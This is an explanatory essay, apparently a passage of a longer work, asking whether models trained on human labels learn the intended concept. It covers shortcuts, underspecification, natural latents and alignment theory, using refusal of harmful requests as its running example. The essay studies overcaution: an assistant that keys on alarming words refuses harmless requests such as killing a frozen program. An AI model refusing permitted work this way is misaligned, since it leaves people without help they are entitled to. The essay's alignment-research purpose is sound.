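# Does a model that matches human concept labels share the concept?

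## What does it mean for a model to share a human concept?

Concepts are the categories people think with, such as bird, chair, lie or harm. Many machine-learning systems, or models, sort things into such categories, and engineers mostly train them on examples. People first judge whether each example falls under a concept, such as whether an email is spam, a photograph shows a cat or a request is dangerous. Each judgment is called a label. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The examples used for this are the training data. Engineers keep other examples, the test data, out of training and count how often the model's outputs match people's labels for them.

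A model can agree closely with human labels on the test data without having learned the concept, because the labels cover a finite number of cases and the concept applies to far more. Philosophers call the full set of cases to which a concept applies, seen and unseen, its extension. The people who gave the labels had some concept in mind, the intended concept, but the model has only their labels to learn from. The gap between the labeled cases and the intended concept's extension matters a good deal when developers use labels to convey safety rules and values, since an assistant that has learned to refuse "harmful" requests will receive requests that nobody thought to label.

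### Four rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a company wants its assistant to refuse requests that seek harm. Each request either seeks harm or doesn't, and either contains an alarming word ("poison", "kill") or doesn't, which makes four kinds of request. Suppose also that in the training data, every harmful request contains an alarming word and no harmless one does. The labelers then see only two of the four kinds, so four different refusal rules fit all their labels.

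| Kind of request | Label | "Harm" | "Word" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and alarming word: "How do I poison my neighbor's dog?" | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| No harm, no alarming word: "How do I bake rye bread?" | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Harm, no alarming word: "How can I secretly read my ex's email?" | none | refuse | allow | allow | refuse |
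| Alarming word, no harm: "How do I kill a frozen program?" | none | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |

A rule assigns one of two verdicts to each of four kinds of request, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The labels settle two of the verdicts and leave two open, so 2² = 4 rules remain. With a third coinciding feature, 64 would remain. Theorists dispute whether counting rules can predict which one a real network will learn. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data equally well.

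Test data is on distribution when it is drawn from the same mix of cases as the training data. Such data cannot distinguish the four rules here, because it contains the same two kinds of request and all four rules score 100% on them. The rules give different answers only off distribution, when the mix changes to include the unlabeled kinds. "Either" then refuses some harmless requests, "both" allows some harmful ones, and "word" makes both mistakes.

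A model that has learned "word" relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but isn't part of the intended concept. Its rule is a shortcut, which scores well on standard tests but fails when the correlation breaks. A model might instead have learned a patchwork, a collection of narrow rules that together reproduce the labels without any general rule behind them. It might have one rule for poison mentioned near a person or pet, another for passwords that belong to someone else, and thousands more. A patchwork won't necessarily fail where the shortcut does, and with enough rules it might handle both the email request and the frozen program correctly.

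### Reference, significance and conception

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, who asked whether chatbots could share the concepts they would need to understand us, distinguishes three respects in which concepts can match or differ: reference, cognitive significance and conception. Two concepts match in reference when they pick out the same things. Cognitive significance concerns how things look to the thinker. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but someone can use both names without realizing this, so the two concepts differ in cognitive significance while sharing a reference. A conception is the body of beliefs, examples and prototypes that a thinker connects with a concept. A Leibniz scholar and a casual reader have very different conceptions of Leibniz but can still talk about him without confusion.

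Butlin argues that thinkers can share a concept without sharing a conception. A medical chatbot might have detailed information about the causes and treatments of headaches without ever having felt one. Some philosophers would say that it therefore lacks the concept of a headache, because they think nobody can have concepts such as pain or red without the matching experience. Butlin replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, surely understood the English word "red".

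Butlin does set a condition on form, taken from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which is that a thinker must be able to recombine its concepts. A creature that can think "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" must also be able to think "my skin is green". A more demanding version also requires the thinker to form new combinations without anything present to prompt them, as a doctor does when hypothesizing that a rash is shingles. A model whose only representation of harm was a switch that triggers refusals would not meet the condition. It would have to be able to combine harm with whatever else it can represent, so that it could register, for example, that a novel's villain intends harm or that a refusal would itself cause harm.

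### Borrowing a concept through language

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued in the 1970s that a concept's reference often doesn't depend on what the individual thinker knows. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell the trees apart, and speakers rely on one another for this as they do for other kinds of work.

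Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that a person's community helps determine what their beliefs are about, as well as what their words mean. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to the thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient gives up the belief. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and the same words heard and spoken, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. There the patient's remark about the thigh is not a mistake, and the word does not mean arthritis. Burge concludes that this second patient has no beliefs about arthritis. The patient is internally the same in both cases, so the difference in what the beliefs are about must come from the community. On this view, called social externalism, someone with a partial or faulty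 grasp of a concept can share it by using the common language.

Butlin extends the point to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, then changes its usage when the user corrects it. It has deferred to speakers who know better, much as Burge's patient did, and Butlin counts it as sharing their concept.

Some philosophers deny that Burge's arthritis patient shares our concept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal hold that he has a different one, perhaps "tharthritis", and take his odd inferences about thighs as evidence. Burge never settled how much understanding someone needs to have a concept. Other critics accept Burge's conclusion about the patient but deny that it applies to machines. *The Outputs of Large Language Models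 are Meaningless* (2025) cites Saul Kripke's view that a speaker who borrows a word's reference must intend to defer to the people it comes from. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows that the patient can think about arthritis because he belongs to our linguistic community, but argues that language models belong to no such community. But Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the text a model learns from has a natural history that connects it to the world, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

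Butlin's own answer for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was no, because of what the model was trained to do rather than anything about community. On Butlin's account, what a system represents depends on the job its makers shaped it to do. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, which requires representing the word "skin" and the words that tend to appear near it, but not skin itself. Uses that people found for GPT-3 after its training don't count on this account, since they played no part in shaping it. GPT-3 did answer 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test without any worked examples, but Butlin attributed this to a correlation between likely sentences and true ones, and expected the model to repeat common misconceptions just as readily.

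The assistants in wide use today go through further training, which changes the argument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank sample answers by standards such as honesty and harmlessness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the assistant is rewarded for answers that the second model rates highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this gives the assistant a function it can perform well only if its statements fit the world. A false statement is now a failure at that function, whereas before this training it was at worst an improbable string. They are more tentative about models without such training, and they do not claim that any of these systems understands what it says. Their argument concerns what the assistant's states are about, and it does not settle whether the assistant's verdicts are right. If harm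 and alarming words always occur together in the answers that people rank, an assistant that detects only alarming words will earn the same rewards as one that detects harm.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning does not require reference. They think it comes from conceptual role, the relations between one concept and others, and that language models probably capture important parts of that role. This remains disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that these models have structured internal representations of aspects of the world, but objects that they acquire them by predicting text, without the social participation and bodily action that externalists consider decisive.

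Even if the externalist argument shows that a model shares a human concept, though, people who rely on the model can't assume it will apply the concept correctly. Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis but wrongly believes he has it in his thigh. An assistant could likewise share the concept of harm, in Burge's sense, and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. The patient's willingness to accept the doctor's correction is more useful to people who rely on a model, and a model might have or lack that willingness whatever its score on the test data.

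### How far people share concepts with one another

A model can hardly share a concept with people more fully than people share it with each other, so human disagreement has to set the standard. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They gathered 511,400 judgments on 10,000 images, about 51 for each, and released them as CIFAR-10H. They chose these blurry images partly because people disagree too little about sharp ones. Even so, the disagreement is concentrated in a minority of hard images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports uncertainty scores below 0.1 for more than 80% of the images.

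A model can also give the same top answer as people but differ from them over the alternatives. Peterson and colleagues found systematic differences of this kind on some images, even with their best conventionally trained network. When they trained networks on the full spread of human answers instead of a single label, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set less similar to the training data, which used gazelles in place of deer, for instance. The gains are small, but larger on the less similar images.

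People disagree more about language than about pictures. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared three datasets by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. Mean entropy was 0.62 for judgments of politeness and 0.59 for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.24 for CIFAR-10H images, even though the subset they chose over-represents contested images. They argue that where people legitimately disagree, models should be trained on the spread of answers, and that the majority vote discards information. Disagreement about harm is surely more like disagreement about politeness than disagreement about what an image shows.

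*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people who use the same word have different concepts. The researchers asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, and asked each question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Clustering the answers, with an allowance for people's inconsistency, suggested that the population holds at least ten to thirty variants of the concept behind a common noun. Participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. However, the questions were about similarity, and people who disagree about what a finch most resembles will still agree that it is a bird. The study is therefore mostly evidence that conceptions vary, and weaker evidence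 about extensions.

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, come closer to studying extensions because they analyzed people's judgments about what belongs in a category. For most of the eight categories, people fell into subgroups that used different criteria for membership, rather than just applying the same criteria more or less strictly. The subgroups' criteria were similar, typically differing in one component.

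This variation does not justify the "word" rule. Putnam warned that a sharp extension is an idealization, since words like "tree" have borderline cases and the border itself is fuzzy. But the question about the frozen program is far from a borderline case of harm. It is fair to expect a model to agree with people on cases where they agree with one another, but not on cases where they differ.

### Three senses of sharing

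Saying that a model shares a human concept can mean that it labels the tested cases as people do. All four rules in the table, including the shortcut, meet this standard as long as the test cases come from the training distribution.

In a stronger sense, sharing a concept can mean that the model gives the same verdicts as humans on all cases except borderline ones. The two concepts then have the same extension. Of the four rules, only "harm" meets this standard. Nobody can check every case, so the evidence has to come from well-chosen off-distribution cases, theory about how models learn, or inspection of the model's internals.

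Sharing a concept can also mean that the model gives the same verdicts as people for the same reasons. Philosophers have a stock example of different concepts with the same extension. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals but are still different concepts. A sufficiently complete patchwork would likewise give the same verdicts as the general rule for different reasons. Since people's own criteria differ slightly, "the same reasons" here can only mean reasons within the range found among people.

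A system's test score is a poor guide to how it reaches its answers. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes it from Newton's formula, which ignores air friction, and gets 76% right. Asking about a time missing from the table exposes the difference, because only the second system can answer. If the table included every time anyone might ask about, no question would reveal which system was using the formula.

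## Can theory say which concept a model will learn from labels?

When harm and alarming words always occurred together, four refusal rules fit the labels. Real inputs have thousands of features, and the number of rules that fit grows far faster than the number of features. Some theorists conclude that labels can't convey a concept by themselves. Others reply that a learner never picks among those rules at random. Their theorems and measurements give some reason to expect a learner to pick the rules people use.

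### Counting the concepts that fit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the counting argument in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He was responding to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to make more intelligent machines value what the simple ones had learned to recognize. Yudkowsky had earlier objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, and Hibbard had replied that a system better than people at recognizing expressions would hardly be fooled by those.

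Yudkowsky begins his reply by arguing that there are too many possible concepts for anyone to single one out by labeling images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Each concept divides these into the images it covers and the images it doesn't, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the number of images.

Suppose each case is described by ten yes/no features. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and since a concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each one, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts. Labels for 200 different cases leave 824 unlabeled, so 2⁸²⁴ concepts, or about 10²⁴⁸, still fit. Exactly half of these assign "yes" to any given unlabeled case, so a learner that weighted them all equally could do no better than chance on the unlabeled cases. To do better, a learner has to favor some concepts before it sees any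 labels, which is why Yudkowsky calls supervised learning almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

Some of what a concept involves may have no effect on the labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to keep her alive. People sorting the living from the dead in ancient Greece never faced such a case, so the considerations that bear on it did not affect their labels, and no learner could recover those considerations from the labels. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on people's values, and he includes "smile", in the sense that Hibbard's plan needed.

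### How 0.1% error becomes 20%

None of this prevents a test score from being informative about new cases of the same kind. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly drawn test cases, its error rate on that mix of cases is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This holds whichever of the 2⁸²⁴ concepts the model has learned. But the overall error rate is an average in which each kind of case counts in proportion to how common it is:

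overall error = sum over kinds of (share of cases × error rate on that kind)

Suppose a model gets every case of one kind wrong and everything else right, and this kind makes up 0.1% of the training mix. The overall error is then 0.1%. If the same kind makes up 20% of the cases in deployment, the same model has an error of 20%. The error grows by a factor of 200, the ratio of the new share to the old one. If the model got only half of these cases wrong, its error would grow by the same factor, from 0.05% to 10%. If the kind never occurs in training, the ratio has no upper limit, and the error in deployment can be as high as the kind's share there, whatever the test score. Testers can easily miss the problem even when the kind does occur, since a test of 1,000 cases drawn from a mix with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

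Even if the mix of cases stays the same, a model with a better average score can be worse in practice when some errors matter more than others. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes two self-driving systems that engineers score by how well they predict what human drivers did. System A predicts slightly better on wide, empty roads, where it hardly matters whether the car keeps a little to the left or right. System B predicts better when a rare hazard is in the way. Because hazards are uncommon, System A can get the better average score despite being catastrophically worse at driving safely.

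### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that chance can determine which errors a model makes. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases in which a spurious feature improves predictions on the training distribution. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried information about the diagnosis, so the highest-scoring model had to use them. In an underspecified pipeline, a model with the intended rule would score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training favors it.

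The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on a large collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. The team also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies typically disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

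The drop that all 50 copies share is much larger than the spread among them, so the choice of seed explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images. These models are also old, but the team found a similar spread in a larger classifier trained on far more data, and in ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The scores of those ten varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. So in these pipelines, the learner's inductive bias was too weak to determine which of several well-fitting rules it would learn.

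### Right verdicts from swapped concepts

A model can also give the right answer in every possible case and still have learned the wrong concepts. The clearest examples come from neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network translates the input into symbols and a fixed program computes the answer from them. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues trained such a system on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The program computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The researchers supplied labels only for the XOR value, not for the digits. In all 20 training runs the system learned to label the pairs correctly, but in 11 of them the network classified every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

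The swap is invisible because it turns matching pairs into matching pairs and differing pairs into differing pairs. In general, let c be the true concepts behind an input, β the program that turns concepts into a label, and α a systematic misreading of the concepts. The misreading is a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c that occurs in the data. No number of further XOR labels would expose it. It would come out if someone reused the digit reader in a program for addition, where 1 + 1 would come to 0.

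Since the labels fit both readings equally well, van Krieken and colleagues want the network to give each a probability of one half. Most neurosymbolic systems can't do this because they assign a probability to each digit separately. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four pairs get a probability of one quarter, so the network gives the correct XOR label a probability of only one half. A network that assigned probabilities to whole pairs could split its probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it learned to do this after the researchers changed the training objective to encourage it.

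The most reliable remedy is to label the inner concepts as well. This is expensive, but Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* that very few such labels can be enough. In one of their tasks, the label is the sum of two digits, so a label of 10 fits nine different pairs. They used one labeled image of each digit and trained the model by comparing new images with these examples. Its accuracy on the individual digits was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method without the labeled examples.

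An ordinary classifier has no component designated for "first digit", so its concepts can't be swapped in exactly this way. But a developer who trains a model on verdicts about harm and later relies on its concepts of consent or intent faces a similar problem, because the labels constrain those concepts only through the final verdict.

### Why a learner might find human concepts anyway

Many years after *Magical Categories* appeared, a reader commented that counting arguments of this kind are wrong, or at least irrelevant, because they ignore the strong inductive biases of real learners. The essay had mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing games, and neural networks now play chess very well. The reader also asked a language model about the tiny smiley faces and got the answer a person would give.

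In the ten-feature example, the right bias can let a learner identify the concept from 200 labels. Suppose a learner considers only rules that check a single feature. There are 20 of these, because each feature can count for or against. Any two that check different features disagree on half of all cases, so if one of the 20 is the intended concept, labels for 200 randomly chosen cases will almost certainly rule out the other 19. The 2⁸²⁴ labelings that fit don't matter, because this learner can't adopt most of them. It still can't tell which feature is intended if two features coincide in every labeled case, as harm and alarming words did.

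Real networks can express vastly more than 20 rules. Classical learning theory bounds a learner's error based on the variety of rules the learner can express, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that these bounds are often too loose to explain how well modern networks do on new cases. Since networks do well anyway, something about their training must favor a small subset of these rules. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he wrote that the concept an AI arrives at depends on how it performs induction. The dispute is over whether the favored subset includes the concepts people use. Other commenters added that a correct answer about smiley faces shows only that the model knows what people would say, and that Yudkowsky never doubted that a capable system could learn this.

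John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect human concepts to be in the favored part. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it much more useful than others, so very different minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't narrow down the possible meanings much, which means most of the narrowing must happen before the baby hears the word.

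Their theorem concerns latents, which are variables that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
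- **Redundancy:** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is a good approximate example. Measuring any small region reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the exact motions of molecules in one region give practically no information about the motions in a distant region.

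Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Mediation means that Bob's latent captures everything the two parts of the world have in common. Alice's natural latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that it is among the things the two parts have in common, so Bob's latent must contain it. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this, because Bob might use X₁, one of the two parts, as his latent, and Alice's would then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determined it.

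The theorem also holds approximately. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, the same side will nearly always come up more often in both rounds. It follows that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

This has gaps as an argument that models share human concepts. The theorem assumes that the agents already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. A model trained only on labels doesn't predict much of the world, although a language model trained on a large share of human writing comes closer. Natural latents also don't always exist. Even when Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latent, Bob may not have it as a separate concept, and somebody still has to find the function.

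### Do models converge on one another?

Most of the evidence that actual networks converge comes from comparisons of their internal activity. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models approach a common statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. To test this, researchers use a vision model to convert pictures into lists of numbers, called representations, and a language model to do the same for the pictures' captions. For each captioned picture, they find the ten other pictures with the closest representations and the ten other captions with the closest representations, then count how many of those pictures and captions belong together. The overlap grows as the language models become more capable.

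Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that large networks can score high on similarity by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers in which researchers can look for the best match. They shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and corrected the scores accordingly for 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbors. They concluded that models come to agree on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise locates the convergence in relations between items and not in distances.

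In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the correction can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Koepke and colleagues had also found that the overlap of neighbors collapses on larger sets of pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this collapse to the comparison being finer in a larger set, where the ten nearest neighbors are closer to the original picture.

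It is also unclear what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what is being converged on. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the convergence to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Gröger and colleagues found that this similarity measure is inflated in large networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, so a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a shared grasp of reality. Two models trained on data in which harm and alarming words coincide might converge perfectly on either the harm or the words.

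Agreement about neighbors also doesn't determine where a concept's boundary lies. Two models could both place "How do I kill a frozen program?" near "How do I kill a wasp?" and "How do I close a crashed app?" but draw the line between harmful and harmless requests differently. Any two of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about half of the ObjectNet images, even though the copies had much more in common than a vision model has with a language model.

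### What robust behavior implies

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) reason from an agent's behavior instead of its internal activity. They prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning which things affect which others and how strongly. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a different treatment. Correlations from the old ward may no longer hold there, so to keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

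The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. In a simplified version, suppose that refusing is better than allowing by *a* after one change to the environment, and allowing is better by *b* after another. An observer tells the agent that the first change has occurred with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Refusing is the better choice when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, so an ideal agent switches between the two at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). If it switches at 0.2, then *a* must be four times *b*. With enough of these switching points, the observer can reconstruct every causal relation that bears on the agent's success. If the agent falls slightly short of ideal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

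The result holds for almost all environments, but the agent must cope with every local change to every relevant variable and with random mixtures of these changes. The best decision must also depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the environment. A classifier meets this last condition, but an assistant whose answers influence what people do next does not. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on robust agents whose title extends the claim to cases where decisions affect the environment.

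The theorem assumes that an agent is robust, which a developer can't establish from a high test score. Training across many environments gives a learner an incentive to acquire a causal model, but Richens and Everitt point out that no learner can acquire one if its training data doesn't determine it. The theorem also takes the standard of success as given, so an agent that earned its reward by detecting alarming words could have an excellent causal model of how alarming words get into requests.

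### Is "harm" as natural as "tree"?

Kinds of tree come close to meeting the two conditions for a natural latent. A leaf and a piece of bark from the same oak are each enough to identify the species, and for someone who knows the species, the leaf gives little further information about the bark. Harm is much further from meeting the conditions. Redundancy fails because often no single part of the situation is enough to settle whether there is harm. For example, someone who reads the question "How do I get into this account?" can't tell from it whose account it is, and learning the name on the account wouldn't show them what the person asking plans to do.

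What people *say* about harm may be more natural than harm itself. Almost everyone would condemn poisoning a neighbor's dog, so one person's verdict is a good guide to another's, and a variable that captures what people agree on would help a model predict human writing. This gives some reason to expect a language model to learn a fairly standard concept of harm, at least for cases people agree on, but less reason where people disagree, as they often do about politeness, or where a new technology raises a question nobody has answered yet.

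Even if all human concepts were natural, labels would still have to indicate which one people had in mind. Yudkowsky remarked that an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. Labels that covered only apples would fit all three descriptions. Similarly, "contains an alarming word" is a simple concept and perhaps a more natural one than "seeks harm". A learner biased toward natural concepts could dismiss the roughly 10²⁴⁸ arbitrary rules, but it would still have to choose between these two concepts.

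The choice may then need only a few labels, however. The networks in the XOR experiment had no trouble telling the two digits apart, even in the 11 runs in which they swapped them. In the digit-sum task, one labeled example per digit was enough to connect most images with the right digit. If value concepts are natural, a few well-chosen labels might be enough to pick them out too. If they aren't, the labels have to specify each concept's boundary case by case, and the counting argument applies in full.

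### Guarantees about requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that developers break the intended behavior down into many separate requirements, and then study whether a model that meets some of them will meet the rest. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, builds on the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which concerns how many examples a learner needs before its error on new examples from the same distribution is probably small. In Aligned-PAC a requirement consists of a way to score errors (ℓ), a distribution of cases (D) and the highest acceptable average loss (τ). The requirements themselves come from a distribution, T, and the aim is to find a model h that minimizes the probability of violating a randomly drawn one:

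P₍ℓ, D, τ₎ ∼ T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over cases x from D > τ ]

In the driving example, one requirement might cover stop signs and another might cover collisions with rare hazards. Each has its own cases and threshold, so a system can't make up for collisions by predicting human steering more accurately on wide roads. Designers can also give hazards as much weight as they like, however rare they are in traffic.

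The main results concern how to check a finished model. One procedure draws requirements at random, tests the model on fresh cases for each, and accepts it only if it passes every test. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements. The procedure then draws 2 ln(1/0.05)/0.01, or about 600, requirements and tests the model on ln 2/(2 × 0.1²), or about 35, cases for each, which makes 21,000 cases in total. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's size, how it reaches its answers, or how many rules it could have learned.

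Another result, about training, also exists but needs stronger assumptions. The method trains a series of models, each time putting more weight on the requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks a model from the series at random for each answer. The average performance of this ensemble provably satisfies every training requirement. The proof assumes that some single model could satisfy practically all requirements with room to spare, and that ordinary training finds a good enough model for every weighting. For 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem gives about 24,000 rounds as sufficient, each with its own trained model, so it is more a proof that the approach can work than a practical method.

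Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua establish how many requirements a model must learn from before it will probably satisfy others it never trained on, but only under restrictive assumptions, and they leave the general question open. All their guarantees also depend on the distribution of requirements that somebody chose. If that distribution contains hundreds of near-duplicates about poison and passwords but no requirement to answer harmless questions that contain alarming words, a model that has learned "word" can pass all 600 checks. They propose that an AI agent could generate requirements and look for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail, though they warn that the agent might share the learner's blind spots. A developer who thinks of the missing requirement needs only a few cases to catch "word", but the theory provides no way to notice that the requirement is missing.

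## What do systems learn when a shortcut fits every label?

Theory doesn't settle which feature a learner will use when two features fit the labels, so researchers have run experiments. They correlate an intended feature with a spurious one in the training data, separate the two in the test data, and see which one the learner's answers depend on.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but once the shapes can appear anywhere, it does no better than guessing. It has learned to sort the pictures by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because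 the moons are smaller. People usually sort such pictures by shape, but nothing in the training data favors that rule over the other two.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts like this one from overfitted rules. An overfitted rule matches the training data but fails even on new cases of the same kind, so ordinary test data exposes it.

Animals and students also take shortcuts when a narrow test rewards something other than the ability it is supposed to measure. Some rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the color of its walls, which was surprising because rats have crude color vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. This story is an anecdote that one of the team heard from a colleague in the 1990s. A student who has memorized a chapter on Hannibal may likewise outscore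 one who understands the history if the exam asks how many elephants he had.

The correlation can also arise without anyone planting it. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it fairly well without much information about the patient's lungs.

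### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, is probably the dataset that researchers have used most to study the problem. They made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the water backgrounds as oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds as forests. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and 184 show a landbird on water. In testing, half of each kind of bird appears on each background.

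The team trained ResNet-50, the image classifier from the underspecification experiments, and measured its test accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background. Its average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination where it did worst, was 60.0%. That combination, waterbirds on land, barely affects the average because it makes up only 1.2% of the training data.

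The background contradicted the label in 240 training images. The network classified all of them correctly by the end of training. But when the team stopped training early, the network got only 7% of the worst group's training images right, although its average test accuracy was already 93.8%. It apparently learned a rule for the common cases first and fitted the exceptions later, and what it learned from the exceptions only partly carried over to new images.

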